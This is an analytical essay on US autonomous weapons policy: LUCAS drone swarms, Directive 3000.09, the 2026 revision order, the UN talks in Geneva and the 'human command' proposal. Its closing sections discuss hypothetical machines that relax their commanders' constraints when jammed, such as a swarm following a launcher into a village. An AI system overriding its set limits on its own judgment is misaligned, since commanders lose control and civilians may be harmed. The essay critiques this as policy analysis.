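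The United States is trying something larger with LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that American engineers copied from Iran's Shahed 136. It costs about $35,000, and American forces first used it in combat in the 2026 war with Iran. SOFX's *Pentagon Taps Shield AI to Power LUCAS Drone Swarms With Hivemind Software* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon chose Shield AI to put its Hivemind software into the drone, and that a demonstration of 10 or more drones under one operator is planned for the second half of the year. If air defences destroy some of the drones, the others change their routes.

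The orchestrator translates an operator's intentions into instructions for many kinds of vehicle, while Hivemind flies the drones and coordinates them with one another. The orchestrator could pass Hivemind a target, a time and an area to avoid. SOFX mentions "warfighter input" for LUCAS but not spoken orders.

Shield AI says the drones can "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", while one operator keeps command authority. When a drone is jammed, that authority may be limited to what the operator decided before launch. A reconnaissance drone that loses contact can fly home, but a one-way attack drone is not built to land. Its designers would have to give it another way to end a mission safely, such as ditching in the sea, and the operator would need to know where that might happen. A new route that avoids a missile battery could also take an armed drone over a town.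 The operator should be able to rule out such areas beforehand, because approving every new route could take longer than the flight if ten drones change course at once.

### Who would command the fleets

In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to have a four-star commander and powers like those of an armed service. The Pentagon wants to establish it by 1 October 2027, but Congress must pass legislation first (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Strasiser helps lead Project Agincourt, the team preparing for the new command.

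Hegseth also announced new occupational specialties and career paths for "autonomous warfighters". This is in tension with the orchestrator's original aim of letting any service member direct a fleet without special training. Both plans could work if specialists wrote the playbooks, set the limits and decided what drones should do when they lose contact, while ordinary units gave the orders. A sergeant who asked six drones to watch a coast would then share control with people who had settled much of the drones' behaviour months earlier. Vincent does not report whether the new command would direct fleets in battle itself or mainly prepare them for others, so it is not yet clear whom the sergeant would ask to change a playbook.

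## Rules on human judgment over weapons: Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

American policy treats an order to destroy three particular tanks with drones differently from an order to destroy any tanks in a valley, though an operator may use the same screen for both. The policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It covers the design, testing, approval and use of such systems, including requirements for the interface. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it. Governments have been discussing international rules at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but they still disagree about how to describe the part a person must play.

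### What counts as autonomous

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, either one by one or as a "specific target group". Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. Drones sent after three tanks an operator has selected are therefore semi-autonomous, even if they track the tanks and time the attack themselves. Drones sent to attack any tanks in a valley are autonomous, because software chooses which vehicles to hit.

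Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The directive does not require this of every autonomous weapon and bans none outright, so the Pentagon could, with the right approvals, field one that nobody can stop once it is activated.

The classification also depends on how crews use a weapon. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile fired into a crowded strait might home in on a different ship.

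### Requirements for the interface

The directive's general standard is that a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without defining "appropriate". Its requirements for the interface are more specific. So that operators can make informed decisions about targets, the interface must:

- be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform
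- give transparent feedback on the system's status
- provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

An interface that met the first requirement might have kept the air-defence coordinator on the *Vincennes* from pressing the wrong button five times while Aegis displayed "select weapon". But the requirements set no numerical limits. The swarm commander at Fort Campbell received the robots' positions at least half a minute late, and the directive provides no standard for judging whether that is good enough. Designers have to set these limits themselves, and testers have to check whether operators notice when the information is out of date.

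The word "trained" also matters, because it means a screen that would confuse a newcomer can still comply. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training. At least for armed drone fleets, this requirement fits poorly with the Pentagon's hope that any service member could direct a fleet in plain language.

The directive broadly defines failure to include loss of function caused by human error, jamming or "faulty human-machine interaction". In 1988 Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, although its crew had misread it. Under the 2023 definition, the same events could count as a failure of the weapon system, which would give its designers a reason to fix the screen. The directive also states that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by never engaging a target.

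Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the Pentagon with being serious about having a policy but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* warned that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop. The standard is vague for a practical reason, since a crew with twenty seconds to stop a missile cannot exercise the same judgment as one with an hour to plan a strike. But the vagueness also lets a programme office call whatever judgment its screen allows "appropriate", unless somebody senior disagrees.

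### Which weapons need senior approval

Weapons that need this senior check go through it twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must confirm that the design allows appropriate human judgment. Before the weapon enters service, the vice chairman and two under secretaries must confirm that tests with the actual interface and training have demonstrated that the weapon allows such judgment. A substantial change to the software, mission or intended targets requires a new review.

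Many weapons are exempt. The table applies the directive's rules to some examples.

| System | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drones sent after three tanks the operator picked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Drones sent after any tanks in a valley | Yes | Autonomous, and used for attack |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against a missile attack | No | Supervised defence of a staffed site against objects |
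| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel against objects |
| A jammer that picks enemy radars by itself | No | Non-lethal, and does no physical damage |
| An unarmed reconnaissance drone | Directive does not apply | Not armed |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Directive largely does not apply | Not itself a weapon system |

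The exempt weapons in the first five rows must still meet the interface requirements. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but that waiver doesn't cover the interface requirements. Outsiders can't easily check how well these rules work because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

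The last row shows the largest gap. A cruise missile flying to a building that an officer has approved is at most semi-autonomous, no matter how the building got onto the officer's list. The strike on the school in Minab would therefore have needed no senior review under the directive, even if Maven had recommended the site. The directive covers a function that points out possible targets if it is part of a weapon, but exempts it from senior review as a semi-autonomous function as long as the operator selects the targets. The rules thus depend heavily on the operator making a real choice. The witness whose testimony Oliverio reported doubted that the choice is real, saying that an approval button does not demonstrate control.

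The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The extension could also cover a lot of harmless software, such as planning tools that calculate fuel for supply convoys. A narrower rule might cover only software that proposes targets.

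### The revision ordered in 2026

At a Senate hearing on 19 May, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that the directive "was not designed to contemplate". She pointed to the administration's request of $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had $225 million that year, according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). The request was more than 240 times that amount.

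Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He cited more capable technology, the threat from adversaries, and lessons from the war with Iran, though Army Times does not report which lessons he meant. He also argued that the policy should change more often and distinguish between autonomous systems by their level of risk, which varies across uses from clearing mines to intercepting hypersonic missiles from space. These are good reasons to revise the directive, but they could support either stricter or looser rules. The Minab strike, for instance, would be a reason for more checks on targeting software.

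Trump's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that because AI is changing quickly. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which is impossible with a drone that is out of contact.

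Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. He feared that a rushed revision could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also feared that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked six questions, which covered targeting recommendations as well as weapons, and wanted answers by 26 June. One was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

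The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile approved its own rules. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the rules stress human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but largely endorse autonomous weapons and urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A law would be harder to loosen than a directive, which the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise without Congress, as an expert told Small Wars Journal.

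The 90-day deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Reviewing the rules every year could keep them up to date, but it could also cause trouble for designers, since a weapon might pass its first senior review under one version and face its second under another.

### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March that 128 states were about to discuss a non-binding text that could lead to rules. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, had been revising the draft from one meeting to the next.

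In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty. When the March session opened, more than 40 states supported starting negotiations based on the chair's draft. By the end of the week more than 70 did, including a group of African states, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that supports such a move. That is over half of the 128, but the consensus rule requires more than a majority.

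In 2023 the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic listed ten states that had consistently resisted a binding treaty: the United States, Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom. All ten were investing heavily in military AI. Their positions differed, and some may have changed since then. China, for example, publicly supported a ban in 2018, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ban was based on "technologically and logically implausible criteria".

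For years, "meaningful human control" was the usual phrase for what a treaty should protect. The expert group has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the subject of a background paper the chair submitted in 2025. The new phrase combines the Americans' "judgment" with the "control" that many treaty supporters want. The difference matters because an officer can exercise judgment before launching a weapon and have no control over it afterwards. "Context-appropriate" allows the requirement to vary, for example between a ship's missile defences and a drone over a town.

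At least one delegation still used the older phrase in consultations early in 2026. It wanted to prohibit systems that do not allow for meaningful human control or its newer equivalent, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A government can use treaty supporters' language without wanting a treaty. British doctrine, quoted in The Cove, calls for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", yet Britain was on the clinic's list.

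The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Agreement was probably easier because the chair had planned a report that made no recommendations and left the next step to the convention's Review Conference, as he explained in another United Nations transcript. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to use that conference, due to meet from 16 to 20 November, to open negotiations on a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had called for a finished treaty by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. That deadline was less than six weeks after the conference was due to close.

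### Control or command

Meaningful human control has no agreed definition either. Hepworth and colleagues draw on earlier studies to identify four elements that most versions of the concept share. Operators need the training and information to make informed decisions. They need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The weapon must be predictable and well tested, and somebody must be accountable for it from design to retirement. The argument for this standard is that people cannot fairly be held responsible for a weapon they do not understand or cannot stop.

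Hepworth and colleagues, who work at two Australian universities and RAND Australia, think the standard is poorly suited to war. They argue that it assumes unsophisticated machines and a human who micromanages them. Constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy will try to jam, and waiting for a human gives up the speed that makes autonomy worth having. They add that command already gives armed forces a way to hold people responsible for actions they did not direct in detail.

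Hepworth and colleagues propose an alternative, "meaningful human command", based on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. The commander explains what to achieve and why, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues would treat machines as such subordinates. A machine could divide its task into parts and delegate them to other machines, much as the dispatcher at Fort Campbell assigned robots to a tactic.

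The charge of micromanagement is only partly fair. Hepworth and colleagues themselves accept that people have meaningful control of a machine if they have enough insight and opportunity to intervene, even if they are not steering it remotely. By that definition, the Fort Campbell commander could have had meaningful control of a large swarm without directing each robot.

The comparison with a human subordinate also has limits. A lieutenant shares the commander's training and culture, can ask what an order means, and may face a court martial for exceeding it. Hepworth and colleagues concede that a commander and a machine cannot have mutual trust, and would rely on confidence gained from testing and joint training. But they write that it may not always be possible to predict what such a machine will do, so designers should use constraints to shape its decisions. The U.S. Department of Defense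 requires evidence that weapons "function as anticipated" against an adaptive enemy. An unpredictable machine might still meet this requirement if testers could show that it always stays within its constraints.

### A swarm that loses its radio link

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a route change would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

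This seems sensible. On a one-hour journey, the detour would exceed the three-minute limit by just over a minute, and waiting might have killed the soldier. But Hepworth and colleagues also want their approach to cover weapons, and approval after the fact is of little use if the machine has already killed someone.

Suppose a commander sends 20 one-way attack drones to destroy any rocket launchers they find in a valley between 14:00 and 14:30. Senior officials have approved the drones for this use. A village lies just outside the valley. At 14:05 the enemy jams the link to the commander. The table compares the directive and human command with a strict version of human control, in which someone must be able to intervene throughout.

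| What the drones find | Strict human control | The 2023 directive | Human command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10: a launcher in the valley | No attack, because nobody can intervene | They may attack | They may attack |
| 14:15: a launcher that has driven into the village | No attack | No attack, because it is outside the area and nobody can give new instructions | No attack, unless they may relax the boundary to achieve the aim |
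| 14:20: a bus beside a launcher in the valley | No attack | Depends on how the design accounts for bystanders | Depends on the commander's limits and whether the software recognises the bus |
| 14:35: a launcher in the valley | No attack | No attack, because time has run out | No attack, unless they may extend the time |

Strict control protects the villagers and the people on the bus, but an enemy with a jammer could stop every attack, and the launchers would survive to fire their rockets. A defender of human control could reply that limits on area, time and targets are a form of control if the commander understands them and sets them before launch. This looser version leads to much the same conclusions as the directive, but it also means that no one could intervene when the bus arrives, though a person with that power might have used it.

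Human command differs from the looser version of human control mainly in who may change the limits. Hepworth and colleagues write that machines should act within bounds, but their vehicle relaxes a constraint when it loses contact, and they count this as disciplined initiative. A swarm allowed to do the same might follow a launcher into the village because the commander's aim was to stop the rockets. If the limits on an attack were fixed, human command would be hard to distinguish from the looser version, though the drones could still choose their routes and which of them attacks first.

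Fixed limits are harder to enforce in a swarm than in a single vehicle. Suppose the commander allows six strikes in total, and the jammer also cuts the links between the drones. No drone can then count the others' strikes, so all 20 might attack. Before sending out the swarm, the commander could prevent this by giving only six drones permission to attack. If each of the six had a 70% chance of reaching a launcher, the commander should expect about four strikes instead of six, and would have to decide whether that was enough.

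Before launch, the interface could therefore show the commander each limit and let them decide whether the drones may exceed it if nobody answers their request to do so. The default would be "no" for any limit that affects whom the drones attack. In the story of the wounded soldier, the commander told the vehicle when to report but not what to do if nobody replied.
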